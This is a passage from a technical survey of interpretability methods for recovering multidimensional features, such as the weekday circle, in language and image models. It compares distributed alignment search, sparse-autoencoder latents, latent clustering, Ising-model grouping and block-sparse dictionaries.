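But a deficit specific to the SAE may have a cause other than fragmentation. In all four cases, swapping the selected latents scores 3 to 12 points lower on position than swapping the whole vector, at the best layer. With a perfect SAE, a mask that selected every latent would match the whole-vector swap, no matter how many latents each variable was spread over. So if the mask has no size limit, splitting alone can't push the score below that level. Either the SAE failed to reconstruct part of the relevant activity, or training didn't find a good mask. Fragmentation may make the second problem worse, since a latent that is active on only a few training prompts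 provides little signal for training the mask.

The benchmark adds the base prompt's reconstruction error back after the swap, so whatever the SAE missed keeps its old value. Suppose the SAE reconstructs only 60% of the length of each day's vector on the ideal weekday circle, and the mask selects all seven latents. Changing Friday to Monday then gives 0.6 times Monday plus 0.4 times Friday, which points closest to Sunday. This mistake does not depend on how many latents share the circle.

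The training text also differs. Gemma Scope and Llama Scope were trained on general text, but DAS was trained on the benchmark's own short, formulaic prompts. An SAE may have few latents for "the right answer is in third place" because that situation is rare in ordinary documents. Mueller and colleagues don't separate this cause from the others.

The benchmark also provides little evidence about how many dimensions a variable needs. A carry is either present or absent, so one direction could encode it, and the average vectors for four positions can span at most three dimensions, but DAS used 16 dimensions for each variable. It used an eighth of the residual stream's dimensions for the city attributes (512 in Llama) and half for the letter (2,048 in Llama), which is too many for a compact description.

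The carry results suggest that DAS can pick out a variable other than the intended one. When the pairs differed only in the carry, DAS seemed to find it in Llama's middle layers. But the answer's tens digit always changes with the carry in these pairs, and the same approach failed completely on random pairs. Mueller and colleagues suspect that the subspace encoded that digit instead. The models may have no carry variable, or may store it in a form that no subspace isolates, as the small recurrent networks studied by Csordás and colleagues do with sequences.

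A later competition on the same benchmark showed that the DAS scores can be improved too. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes two extensions of DAS, both from one team. One adds a small nonlinear network during DAS training, and the other adds only a squashing function, tanh. For Llama, the tanh version raised the best-layer score from 83% to 89% for continent, from 64% to 79% for country and from 70% to 79% for language. The network version raised the score for answer position on the colour questions from 91% to 94%. The score for the carry stayed at 65%, so if Llama stores the carry in a nonlinear form, tanh didn't help find it.

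These gains are large for such small changes, which suggests the original DAS runs found subspaces that were far from the best possible. Arad and colleagues themselves ask for more controls. A sufficiently flexible nonlinear method can find almost any variable, including ones the model doesn't have.

### Isolating the effect of dimension

To find out how much dimension matters, one would need to hold everything else fixed. A fair comparison would use a variable with several values, at a layer and token where the model is known to use it:

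1. Train DAS with one dimension, two dimensions and so on, and record the accuracy for each k.
2. Train masks that may select only k latents, from an SAE trained on similar text, with the same pairs and labels.
3. Run DAS on the SAE's reconstructions as well as on the original activations, so that both methods suffer the same reconstruction error.
4. Also swap the span of the k selected latents, to see whether their directions succeed where their activations fail.
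5. Repeat everything for a variable that is equally common but needs one dimension.

For an ideal weekday circle, DAS should rise from about a third with one dimension to 100% with two and stay there, while the latents should improve slowly until the mask contains all seven. We would learn nothing about the shape from dimensions beyond six, because seven average vectors span at most six dimensions however they are arranged.

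Feucht and colleagues ran the first of these steps, trying one to eight dimensions for months and weekdays in Llama 3.1 8B. Eight worked best, and they usually got the best result with the largest subspace they tried. A flat circle would need only two dimensions, but they looked at the last token rather than the day's own token. At the last token, the model stores sums on circles with periods such as 2, 5, 10 and 20. On whole numbers, a period of 2 takes one dimension and the others take two each, so these four alone would need seven. Eight dimensions may therefore be about right for this encoding. The result may also be a sign that DAS uses any extra dimensions it is given.

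Dalili and Mahdavi isolate the effect of dimension in a different way, using artificial activations. They sum four features at a time from a set of 256, each with between 1 and 16 dimensions, and count how many TopK latents account for 90% of the dictionary's contribution to each feature. The features are all equally common and equally large on average, so differences in the count can't come from frequency or size. The experiment has no language model to intervene on, so it measures fragmentation but not its effect on swaps. *MIB* does include interventions, but it lets masks be any size and doesn't compare DAS at different ranks.

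### Subspaces that the model does not normally use

DAS accepts any subspace whose swap produces the right answers, even one that the model does not use on ordinary inputs. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) demonstrates this with a two-dimensional example.

Suppose the first coordinate of an activation is 1 for prompt A and −1 for prompt B, but later layers ignore it. The second coordinate could change the answer, but it is 0 for both prompts. Copying either coordinate from A to B has no effect. Now swap along the diagonal v = (1, 1)/√2 instead. The two projections onto v are 1/√2 and −1/√2, so the patched activation is

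(−1, 0) + (2/√2)·v = (0, 1)

The second coordinate is now 1, which changes the answer. Only the first half of v detects the difference between the prompts, and only the second half affects the output, so the change wrongly suggests that v encodes the difference. Makelov and colleagues call the second half a dormant pathway. Copying the whole activation gives (1, 0), which doesn't change the answer, so comparing the two swaps reveals the error here.

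This problem occurs in real models. In the task with Mary and John, DAS found a single direction among the hidden neurons of an MLP that seemed to carry the position of the names, although this MLP contributes almost nothing to the task. DAS found similar directions for factual recall. Hidden neurons are especially vulnerable because the matrix that maps them back to the residual stream ignores many directions, so DAS has many options for the first half of v. The problem also affects subspaces of more than one dimension.

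Makelov and colleagues don't reject the method altogether. For the same sentences, DAS also found a direction that passed further tests of how the model uses it, and they argue that subspaces of the residual stream are less prone to the illusion. That makes the illusion somewhat less of a concern for the results of *MIB* and of Feucht and colleagues, which come mostly or entirely from the residual stream.

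In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that Makelov and colleagues' definition of an illusion is too broad. It also covers intuitive and desirable explanations, so testing for illusions could lead researchers to throw out good explanations. Wu and colleagues also attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their subspaces, though they credit the examples with moving the field forward.

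The arithmetic of the two-dimensional example is correct whichever side is right about the definition, so accuracy after training can't be the only evidence for a subspace. Weekdays offer a check, because one can also find their plane from the activations, without training on any answers. If two-dimensional DAS found the same plane, a dormant pathway would be an unlikely explanation, because a mixed direction like v would tilt the learned plane away from the one in which the days vary.

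The patched activation (0, 1) is also perpendicular to both originals, so the model may never produce anything like it. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) studies the broader problem of interventions that move activations away from their natural range.

### Where a swap works

An accuracy of 70% can mean that a subspace works fairly well on all inputs, or perfectly on some and not at all on others. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) tell these cases apart with a graph. Each point is a prompt, and a line connects two prompts if swapping the subspace between them gives the predicted answer in both directions. They then search for large groups, or buckets, in which at least 98% of pairs are connected.

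In their simplest test, they fine-tuned GPT-2 small to evaluate the formula (o₁ and o₂) or o₃. DAS found a subspace for the final answer at an early position, with an accuracy of about 78%. The graph showed that the subspace worked mainly when "o₁ and o₂" was false, which is when the answer is the same as o₃. The subspace encoded o₃ rather than the final answer, and the one DAS found for the carry probably also encoded a real variable other than the one it was
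 labeled with.

The second test concerns an ordered variable. Gemma 2 2B answered a question about one of ten short statements, such as who filled a cup with which drink. The hypothesis was that the model looks up the answer by the statement's position. Even swapping the whole vector worked only for the first three positions and the last. When a model uses position this unevenly, a low score for SAE latents on answer position doesn't necessarily reflect a flaw in the dictionary.

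In the third test, a variant of DAS learned a subspace for the language spoken in a city, while trying to leave other attributes such as the country unchanged. Its accuracy on new prompts in Llama 3.1 8B was only 14.3%, but within buckets of English-speaking or Spanish-speaking cities it was about 98%. The 98% is weaker evidence than it sounds, because swapping the language of one English-speaking city for that of another shouldn't change the answer, so the intervention only has to leave the answer intact. Li and colleagues conclude that the method isolated the language only by collapsing it into a few coarse groups. Learned subspaces can also fail to cover all values of a variable.

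The graph would show directly whether a set of latents covers the weekday circle. If only the latents for Monday and Tuesday were selected, prompts about those two days would form one bucket and each of the other five days would form its own. Swapping the whole plane would put all seven days in a single bucket. The graph doesn't settle the dispute over dormant pathways, because a dormant pathway that worked for every prompt would pass.

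## Recovering whole subspaces without labels

Distributed alignment search needs prompts with known answers, so it can find only variables that a researcher already has in mind. A method without labels would have to find the weekday plane in the activations for ordinary text. Researchers have tried regrouping the latents of a trained SAE and training new dictionaries whose units are small subspaces.

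### Grouping latents by direction

Engels and colleagues discovered the circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B by regrouping latents. In its simplest form, their method has four steps.

1. Calculate the cosine similarity between every pair of decoder directions.
2. Connect each pair whose similarity exceeds a threshold, and treat each connected group as a cluster.
3. Run ordinary text through the SAE and rebuild the activations from one cluster alone, skipping tokens on which none of its latents is active.
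4. Plot the principal components of these partial reconstructions, or calculate their separability and mixture indices, and look for irreducible shapes.

The method relies on the autoencoder splitting a subspace among enough latents that neighbouring directions are similar. If n latents are evenly spaced around a circle centred on zero, neighbouring directions have a cosine similarity of cos(2π/n), which is 0 for four latents, 0.5 for six and 0.62 for seven. With a threshold of 0.5, seven weekday latents form a closed chain, even though the directions for Monday and Thursday have a similarity of −0.90. Four latents on two perpendicular axes would reconstruct the circle just as well, but the method would leave them unconnected.

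In a test on artificial data, Engels and colleagues placed two circles in perpendicular planes of a ten-dimensional space, with one circle present at a time. An SAE learned directions that each lay almost exactly in one of the two planes, and clustering grouped these directions by plane without error.

For GPT-2, they sorted about 25,000 latents from layer 7 into 1,000 clusters. They looked at plots for roughly 500 of these and found the days, the months and the years of the twentieth century. Their layer 8 SAE for Mistral had 65,536 latents, too many for the same clustering algorithm, so they connected each latent to its two most similar neighbours and removed connections with a similarity below 0.5. They inspected some 2,000 of the roughly 2,700 resulting clusters and recognised only the days and months as clearly irreducible. The Mistral circles also contained related words in sensible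 places, with "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday and "winter" between December and January.

The two indices can shorten the search, but they can't replace the plots. When Engels and colleagues ranked the 1,000 GPT-2 clusters by the product of the two, days came 9th, years 15th and months 28th. A different combination of the indices ranked months 105th. A low clustering threshold merges all latents into one cluster, and a high one isolates every latent. The weekday cluster in Mistral appeared over a fairly wide range of thresholds in between.

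### Intervening on the plane

Engels and colleagues repeated their circle intervention inside the plane from the weekday cluster to check whether Mistral uses that plane. They projected the activations for the weekday prompts onto the plane, fitted a circular probe there and moved the point to another day. For comparison, they also intervened with the probe fitted to five principal components of those activations. The table gives the average score of the old answer minus that of the new one, so a lower number means a stronger effect.

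| Probe fitted at layer 8 | Used at layer 8 | Used at layer 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the SAE plane | −2.01 | −2.32 |
| Inside five principal components | −2.58 | 0.029 |

The SAE plane is slightly worse at its own layer but much better two layers earlier. The intervention replaces everything outside the plane with an average, so we would expect a result near zero if the inserted point gave the model no information about the day. The ordinary probe at layer 6 gave roughly that result.

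Engels and colleagues suggest that the SAE may have found a truer, or at least more robust, feature than the probe. Another, simpler explanation is that the ordinary probe has ten parameters to fit, and its five principal components come from 49 nearly identical prompts. The probe in the SAE plane has only four parameters, and the SAE learned its directions from over a billion tokens of varied text. A probe restricted to the two largest principal components would help show how much of the difference comes from the SAE.

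The test also relies partly on labels. They chose the cluster by eye and used the names of the days to fit the probe inside the plane. But labels help a probe less in two dimensions than in five. If the model stored the seven days in arbitrary positions, a linear map from two of the six dimensions they span would reproduce only a third of a circle's variance on average, compared with five sixths from five dimensions. So the result is good evidence that clustering found a plane the model uses, at least for days of the week in Mistral.

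### Grouping latents by joint activity

Bhalla and colleagues group latents by when they are active. They argue against comparing decoder directions, because latents that act as coordinates for a shape may be perpendicular, and latents at opposite ends of a shape may point in unrelated directions.

Let sᵢ be +1 if latent i is active on a token and −1 if it isn't. They describe the joint pattern with an Ising model, which physicists originally developed for magnets:

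p(s) ∝ exp( Σ_{i<j} J_ij sᵢ sⱼ + Σᵢ hᵢ sᵢ )

The field hᵢ accounts for how often latent i is active. The coupling J_ij is positive if latents i and j tend to be active together and negative if they tend to exclude each other, with all other latents held fixed. If there were only two latents, the coupling would be

J = ¼ ln[ P(both)·P(neither) / (P(only i)·P(only j)) ]

For example, suppose two latents are each active on 10% of tokens. If they are independent, both are active on 1% of tokens and J is 0. If both are active on 5%, J is 0.71, and if both are active on only 0.1%, J is −0.63.

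Holding the other latents fixed removes indirect links. For example, a latent for Mondays and a latent for January might appear related because both are common in calendars. If a third latent for calendar text explains the connection, the coupling between the first two is zero.

The signs of the couplings also indicate how the dictionary represents a shape. Bhalla and colleagues expect mostly positive signs under capture, mostly negative signs under shattering, and a mixture under dilution.

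To find groups, they fit the couplings and run a standard algorithm for detecting communities in networks. They ignore the couplings' signs at this stage, so latents that exclude one another can end up in the same group. They then check that a few principal components describe each group's activations well.

Bhalla and colleagues applied this procedure to one of their SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B and found groups for temperature, colour and political bias, which they already knew to look for. They also found a group they had not anticipated, for how uncertain or imprecise a measurement is in scientific text. They present the procedure as a way to generate hypotheses.

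The approach has two difficulties that better fitting won't remove. First, strong exclusion doesn't imply a continuous variable, since latents for commas and full stops also exclude each other. Second, exclusion between rare latents is hard to detect. Two independent latents that are each active on one token in 10,000 coincide about once in 100 million tokens, so detecting exclusion between latents this rare would take several hundred million tokens. The dictionary in this experiment has 32,768 latents, which form 537 million pairs.

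Dilution is a further problem because its mixed couplings don't form clean communities, according to Bhalla and colleagues' theory. They also conclude that real SAEs mostly dilute their variables, and they call regrouping a "workaround, not a solution".

### Does cosine similarity fail?

Bhalla and colleagues compared five measures of similarity between latents: cosine similarity of decoder directions, correlation of activations, pointwise mutual information, Ising couplings and conditional co-activation (how often one latent is active when the other is). They used labels to choose the three best latents for each of three variables (colours, weekdays and temperature), then plotted the similarity of every pair. A good measure should give high values to pairs of latents for the same variable and low values to pairs for different variables. Ising couplings and conditional co-activation did this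 most clearly, while cosine similarity and correlation failed.

This seems to contradict the success of Engels and colleagues, but the test is small. Nine latents give 36 pairs, only nine of which join latents of the same variable. The test also leaves out the intermediate latents that clustering needs. On a circle with seven latents, Monday and Thursday belong to the same cluster only because Tuesday and Wednesday connect them. With only three of the seven latents, some pairs must have negative similarity.

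The choice of latents may have made this worse. Bhalla and colleagues may have chosen the nine latents as they do for restricted R², by how much of the *remaining* variance each one explains. If so, the procedure favoured directions that differ from those already chosen, which would put cosine similarity at a disadvantage.

The test doesn't show that the Ising model is necessary either, because conditional co-activation, a much simpler measure, worked about as well. That measure is high only for latents that are active together, so the chosen latents probably overlapped. The comparison doesn't test the Ising model's main advantage, which is that it can also group latents that exclude one another.

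Cosine similarity can find a circle split finely among many latents, as it did for the days and months, but it will miss a variable whose latents point in very different directions. Nobody knows how many variables Engels and colleagues missed for this reason. They suggest combining cosine similarity with a measure of how often two latents are active on the same inputs.

Once a group of latents is known, the latents' directions are more useful than their activations. For weekdays and colours, Bhalla and colleagues reproduced the continuous shape better by projecting the model's activations onto the span of three latents' directions than by decoding those latents.

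### Dictionaries made of blocks

The subspace-aware sparse autoencoder (SASA) of Dalili and Mahdavi replaces single directions with subspaces during training. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) do the same with the block-sparse featurizers they describe in *Structuring Sparsity*. Both dictionaries consist of blocks, each with a few decoder directions, and both have a TopK form that works as follows:

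1. For each block g, the encoder calculates a short vector of coordinates, z_g = E_g x.
2. The dictionary compares the lengths ‖z_g‖ and keeps the k longest vectors, setting all others to zero.
3. The decoder adds up the contributions of the active blocks, x̂ = Σ D_g z_g.

If a block's two directions span the weekday plane, its coordinates are (cos θ, sin θ), a vector of length 1 at every angle. The block is therefore as likely to be selected on Monday as on Thursday. But in an ordinary TopK SAE, each latent's value depends on the angle, so different latents are selected on different days.

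The coordinates must be allowed to be negative. With ReLU, a block with two perpendicular directions could reach only a quarter of its plane, the part where both coordinates are positive. Fel and colleagues therefore remove ReLU and use only the length of the whole vector to decide whether a block is active. Rotating the directions within a block doesn't change this length, so the choice depends on the subspace and not on the axes that training found.

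They justify the design with a simple probabilistic model. Suppose each feature is absent most of the time and, when present, can take any position inside a ball in its own subspace with equal probability. If the dictionary is fixed, the most probable description of an activation then minimises the reconstruction error plus a constant for each active *block*, however many of its coordinates are in use. Finding the exact minimum is generally infeasible for a large dictionary, so they propose three approximations:

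| Variant | Encoder | How it limits active blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | Learned separately from the decoder | Keeps the k longest blocks |
| Grassmannian | The decoder transposed, times one learned scale; directions within a block are perpendicular | Keeps the k longest blocks |
| Group Lasso | Learned separately from the decoder | Penalises the sum of the blocks' lengths and shrinks each block, setting short ones to zero |

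The Group Lasso variant shows why blocks remove the incentive to divide a circle. For a circle of radius 1, an ordinary L1 penalty approaches its minimum of 1 only as the number of latents grows without limit. With a block of two perpendicular unit vectors, the Group Lasso penalty is exactly 1 at every point, and more blocks can't lower it.

### A penalty that favours one block

A model with no incentive to split a subspace may still split it if it also has no incentive to keep it whole. For example, two blocks can both span the plane of a circle, with each active for half of the points. Reconstruction is still perfect with one active block per point, so a loss that measures only reconstruction has the same value as it would with a single block.

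Dalili and Mahdavi add a term that does distinguish them. SASA minimises

Σ ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·Σ_g ‖D_g E_g‖_*

where the matrix D_g E_g turns an activation directly into the contribution of block g. The symbol ‖·‖_* is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. It equals 2 for a block that returns every point of a plane unchanged and 6 for one that does so in six dimensions, so the penalty discourages a block from using more dimensions than it needs. It depends on the weights and not on the tokens, so a second block that covers the same plane adds the penalty a second time.

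Their Theorem 11 states this precisely for one feature whose values are spread evenly over a sphere of radius t in d_f dimensions. It assumes that only one block can be active, that blocks have at least d_f dimensions and that λ lies between 0 and t²/d_f. Every global minimum of the average loss then uses a single block, whose decoder spans exactly the feature's subspace. These minima can differ only in which block they use and how that block's axes are rotated.

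The proof looks at the second moment of the activations that a block receives, meaning their average squared size in each direction. If this is m in some direction, the best block returns a share

1 − λ/(2m)

of that component and has a cost of λ − λ²/(4m). If m is less than λ/2, the block ignores the direction and the cost is m. This cost grows less and less steeply with m, so it's cheaper to send all the points to one block than to divide them.

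For a circle of radius 1 and λ = 0.1, m is 0.5 in both directions, and one block has a total loss of 0.19. If two blocks each cover two opposite quarters of the circle, the total loss rises to about 0.33. The single block still shrinks every vector by 10%, so SASA has a form of the shrinkage that L1 causes.

Dalili and Mahdavi's theorem has limits similar to those of their L1 result. It identifies the lowest point of the loss but doesn't prove that training reaches it. It also covers only one feature, which is always present. In a real dictionary, m includes the tokens on which the feature is absent, so a feature present on one token in a thousand has a thousandth of the second moment it would have if it were always present. With the same λ for every block, a penalty strong enough to keep common features whole could erase rare ones. For several features at once, Dalili and Mahdavi refer to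 older results on recovering the right blocks when the subspaces are nearly perpendicular, but those results assume that the correct blocks are already in the dictionary.

On the circle, sphere and helix that standard SAEs had fragmented, one SASA block covered each shape.

### SASA on language models

Dalili and Mahdavi trained SASA on GPT-2 and Mistral 7B and compared it with existing SAEs for the same models. The Mistral SAE came from Engels and colleagues. The prediction score in the table measures how well the model still predicts text when it runs on the reconstructed activations. Lower absorption is better.

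| | GPT-2, standard | GPT-2, SASA | Mistral, standard | Mistral, SASA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 300 million | 150 million | 1 billion | 500 million |
| Sparsity (L0) | 60 | 60 | 285 | 80 |
| Variance explained | 99.1% | 98.8% | 96.7% | 98.6% |
| Prediction score | 98.0% | 97.0% | 94.1% | 95.1% |
| Mean absorption | 37.2% | 6.6% | 24.0% | 18.3% |

These comparisons are not controlled, because the SAEs differ in training text and settings as well as architecture. The sparsity of the two Mistral dictionaries also differs by a factor of more than three. An active block can use several coordinates, so 80 and 285 are comparable only if both count coordinates.

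A second experiment is fairer because Dalili and Mahdavi trained all the dictionaries themselves, on layer 7 of GPT-2, with the same data and number of tokens. The interpretability score, computed automatically, measures how well a written label describes a latent.

| Dictionary | Interpretability score | Mean absorption | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.710 | 0.267 | 1.000 |
| JumpReLU | 0.698 | 0.553 | 1.000 |
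| Gated | 0.669 | 0.240 | 1.000 |
| TopK | 0.831 | 0.114 | 0.993 |
| BatchTopK | 0.840 | 0.192 | 0.993 |
| SASA with TopK | 0.833 | 0.046 | 0.989 |

The three SAEs at the top reconstruct the activations almost perfectly, which suggests they were much less sparse than the others, so the closest comparison is with TopK. SASA reduced mean absorption from 0.114 to 0.046, with about the same interpretability and slightly worse reconstruction. This is a clear improvement, but the absorption test doesn't measure fragmentation. It concerns first letters, and a property such as "starts with S" needs only one direction, so the test doesn't show whether a circle occupies one block.

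The same table weakens the claim that SASA needs less data. Using less data would help because collecting activations takes up most of the training time. For a million tokens on Mistral, it takes about 197 seconds, compared with 8 seconds for the SAE's own calculations. Dalili and Mahdavi point out that SASA matches standard SAEs with half the tokens. But when the number of tokens was equal, every standard SAE reconstructed GPT-2's activations slightly better than SASA did. The standard SAEs may have had more data than they needed.

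Their theory doesn't settle the matter for small features. They prove that

128·d_f²·ln(2d/δ)·t²/ε²

samples are enough to recover a feature's subspace to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. For a circle in GPT-2's 768 dimensions, with ε a tenth of the radius and δ = 0.05, this is about 530,000 samples. An SAE that covers the circle with 32 directions needs only a few hundred samples to use each direction at least once, according to the calculation they apply to standard SAEs. The large number doesn't mean that SASA is inefficient, because the bound is extremely loose. Without noise, two points that don't lie on one line through the centre already determine the plane exactly. Their comparison favours SASA clearly only for features of many dimensions, where the number of directions grows exponentially.

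The most direct evidence about multidimensional variables is block 1473 in GPT-2, which has six directions and is active for days, months, years and seasons. In plots of the block, these four categories occupy different regions, and the seasons appear in cyclic order. By comparison, the clusters that Engels and colleagues found in GPT-2 for days, months and years contain 9, 16 and 10 latents, or 35 in total.

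The block reduces 35 directions to six, but it combines several variables, so the reduction doesn't show that fragmentation has been cured. A token usually names a day or a month, not both, so if the block stores days and months in different directions, its contents are a mixture under the definition of Engels and colleagues and are therefore reducible. The block also can't hold everything about these concepts, since Dalili and Mahdavi found that capturing 90% of the temporal concepts' variance in the raw activations takes 14 dimensions. A block for days alone that contained the entire circle would be more convincing.

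They acknowledge another limitation. Learning a subspace doesn't reveal how values are arranged within it, and finding out still takes manual inspection.

### Block-sparse featurizers on shapes and images

Fel and colleagues tested their three variants on sums of known shapes, including lines, circles, spheres and tori. For each shape, they found the block whose activity best predicts the shape's presence and measured how much of the shape's variance this block reconstructs.

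| Dictionary | Variance explained by the best unit |
|---|---|
| Three block-sparse variants | 93–97% |
| TopK SAE | about 53% |
| Best possible | 99% |

The result shows that blocks can separate shapes that occur together. The gap to the SAE is less informative, because the test scores an SAE by its best single latent. One direction can explain at most half the variance of a circle centred on zero, so an SAE would score badly even if two pairs of latents captured the circle perfectly.

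They also applied the featurizers to DINOv3, an image model trained without labels. Reconstruction always improved with more blocks, more active blocks or more dimensions per block, so they couldn't use it to choose the best block size. They used description length instead, which is the number of bits needed to transmit an activation at a chosen accuracy. The total includes the list of active blocks, their coordinates, the remaining error and a share of the dictionary.

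The largest difference is in the number of bits needed to list the active units. With G blocks of b directions each and k active blocks, the list takes log₂ C(G, k) bits, where C(G, k) is the number of ways to choose k blocks out of G. An SAE with the same number of active directions needs log₂ C(Gb, kb) bits. For 10,000 blocks of three directions, with ten blocks active, the list takes 111 bits with blocks and 338 with the SAE.

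To decide how accurate the descriptions had to be, Fel and colleagues degraded DINOv3's activations until its performance suffered. Performance on classification and segmentation held up until about 20% of the variance was lost, but performance on depth estimation held up only until about 10%. At both levels of accuracy, blocks gave shorter descriptions than single directions, and at the 20% level, blocks of two to four dimensions gave the shortest.

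This supports blocks as an efficient description of DINOv3, though the calculation treats all combinations of active latents as equally likely. If certain SAE latents usually activate together, one could describe their pattern in fewer bits. Part of the blocks' advantage may therefore come from using an inefficient code for the SAE.

Fel and colleagues found that a single block could detect an ImageNet class better than a single SAE latent at every level of sparsity they tried, and that it was active in more coherent regions of the image. They also found blocks for lighting and shadows. In rendered scenes with a moving sun, the length of one block's vector followed the scene's brightness across different objects. Brightness is a single number, so this shows that the block is meaningful but not that it needs several dimensions.

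The curve detectors of InceptionV1, an older image classifier, are a better example. Earlier researchers had found neurons that each respond to curves at a particular orientation, and SAE latents that each respond to a narrower range. Fel and colleagues trained a Grassmannian featurizer on this model and found one block that is active at every orientation and reconstructs the whole cycle.

The block had 16 dimensions, though a flat circle needs only two. To see how it used them, they showed the model synthetic curves at every orientation θ and separated the block's contribution into waves. The wave with one cycle per full turn accounts for 59% of the variance, the one with two cycles for 18%, and the one with three for 12%. The two-cycle wave doesn't distinguish a curve from the same curve turned by 180 degrees. This could explain an old observation that some curve neurons' responses repeat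 every 180 degrees, since those neurons may read mainly from that wave. Researchers who studied neurons or latents one at a time could not see this structure.

Fel and colleagues also report shapes in the image generator Stable Diffusion XL along which they could steer the generated image. This is evidence that the shapes affect the output, but it comes from an image model and doesn't concern a variable in a language model.

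### Why blocks still split

Fragmentation can still occur with blocks. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, the August 2026 study of artificial shapes, found that some shapes still occupied two blocks, apparently because the two blocks specialised in different directions early in training.

This fits how plain reconstruction error works, since the error is no lower when a single block holds the whole shape. If two blocks already hold perpendicular parts of a shape, removing either increases the error, even though a single block could hold both parts. SASA's nuclear norm wouldn't change this, because two blocks that each hold one of two perpendicular directions have a total penalty of 1 + 1 = 2, the same as one block that holds both. Using a single block lowers the penalty only when several blocks cover the same directions.

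The split also differs from the one L1 causes, because it seems to depend on the path training takes. Different shapes split in different runs, so one could compare several runs and keep the blocks that contain a whole shape, although this is harder when nobody knows the true shapes.

### Other kinds of units

Two further types of dictionary use units that are not single directions. A mixture of factor analysers treats the activations as a collection of clouds, each with its own centre and a few main directions. In Fel and colleagues' artificial test, it explained only 38% of the variance per shape, because it assumes that each activation belongs to one cloud, while the test adds several shapes together. When they kept the subspaces it had learned but added up their contributions, the figure rose to 88%, so the mixture had found roughly the right subspaces but combined them wrongly. Bhalla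 and colleagues trained a mixture on Llama 3.1 8B that explained about 55% of the variance, compared with at least 84% for their SAEs.

*Finding Manifolds with Bilinear Autoencoders* (Dooms and Gauderis, 2025) proposes bilinear autoencoders, in which each latent is a quadratic function of the activation. For example, (v₁·x)² + (v₂·x)² is constant around a circle in the plane of v₁ and v₂, so one latent can detect the circle equally well at every angle.

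### Choices that remain, and the missing causal test

None of these methods finds the number of dimensions entirely by itself. Clustering needs a similarity threshold or a number of clusters, and a person to recognise the result. Block-sparse featurizers use the same block size for every feature. If the blocks are too small, a variable such as the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which needs six dimensions, must occupy several of them. If the blocks are too large, unrelated variables can share one, as days and months do in SASA's block 1473. SASA's penalty can leave some of a block's dimensions unused, but someone must still choose the maximum block size and the strength of the penalty.

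The limit k on the number of active blocks also matters, since every shape in the August study split when k was too high. For real activations, the number of features on a token is unknown, so one can't simply set k to the right value.

Among these results, the weekday plane in Mistral is the only subspace from regrouped latents or blocks that anyone tested by intervening on a language model. Bhalla and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B between weekdays or colours, but they used principal components of prompts with known values instead of their groups of latents. Dalili and Mahdavi leave steering and intervention to future work, and Fel and colleagues study image models. The *MIB* benchmark doesn't include blocks.

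The missing test would be easy to define. For one block g, the patched activation is

x_base + D_g(z_g(source) − z_g(base))

which replaces the block's contribution and leaves everything else alone. If the block contains the weekday circle and is active on all seven days, this swap should change any day into any other, without a search for the right combination of latents. Labels would then be necessary only to identify the block and score the answers, not to learn the subspace.

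## How common multidimensional encodings are

If only a few variables need more than one dimension, researchers can treat the weekday circle as an exception and keep using single directions for almost everything else, but if most variables do, dictionaries of single directions have the wrong basic unit. Engels and colleagues searched two language models and recognised only a handful of irreducible features. But Bhalla and colleagues call curved encodings "ubiquitous" in language models, and Fel, Kowal and Byun, in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, conclude that most concepts in the image models they studied are multidimensional. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers counted different things.

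### What to count

The table describes a hypothetical model with 1,000 features in perpendicular subspaces. The squared length of a feature's vector represents its share of the variance.

| Kind of feature (invented) | Number | Dimensions | Tokens on which each is active | Average squared length when active | Number that affect answers about dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single concepts | 980 | 1 | 1% | 1 | 2 |
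| Cycles and scales | 19 | 2 | 0.1% | 1 | 3 |
| Position in the line | 1 | 6 | 100% | 5 | 0 |

How common are multidimensional features in this model?

- By number, they make up 2% of features.
- They account for 34% of the variance, nearly all of it from position in the line.
- At least one is active on every token. Without position in the line, the figure would be about 2% of tokens.
- They are three of the five features that affect answers about dates, or 60%.

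Counting latents gives a different share. If a sparse autoencoder uses one latent for each single concept, 12 for each cycle and ten for position, about 20% of its latents belong to multidimensional features. Treating each latent as a feature therefore overestimates how common multidimensional features are, because the autoencoder splits each of them across several latents.

The right count depends on the purpose. The last figure in the list is the relevant one for explaining how a model answers questions about dates, and 2% would be badly misleading.

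### The search in two language models

The search by Engels and colleagues is the best starting point for estimating how common these encodings are in language models, because it covered a large part of a dictionary without choosing the variables first. They found three circles in about 500 GPT-2 clusters (0.6%) and two in about 2,000 Mistral clusters (0.1%).

However, one cluster can combine many unrelated features, since the GPT-2 clusters contain 25 latents on average. In Mistral, the method kept only clusters of at least two latents. This excluded every latent without a similar neighbour, probably including the latents for many single-direction features.

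Engels and colleagues were themselves unsure why they hadn't found more interpretable cases. They give four possible reasons:

1. They may have failed to interpret some of the high-scoring clusters.
2. Most multidimensional features may need more than two dimensions.
3. Their clustering may be too weak to find some features.
4. There may not be many to find.

The ranking of the GPT-2 clusters makes the first reason plausible. Besides the days and the years, 25 clusters scored better than the months, and 102 did on the other ranking the researchers tried. The high-scoring clusters include one for the word "such" and one for "B". In both, the points are partly grouped by the next token. Engels and colleagues think this might lend some support to the idea of belief states.

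A belief state is a set of probabilities for the hidden situations a text might be in. Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on sequences from a known random process and found that it stored these probabilities in a fractal pattern. Probabilities for n situations have n − 1 free values, so three situations need two dimensions. If large models stored a belief state at every token, multidimensional encodings would be extremely common when counted by token, but the evidence for this from GPT-2 is only a loose grouping in two plots.

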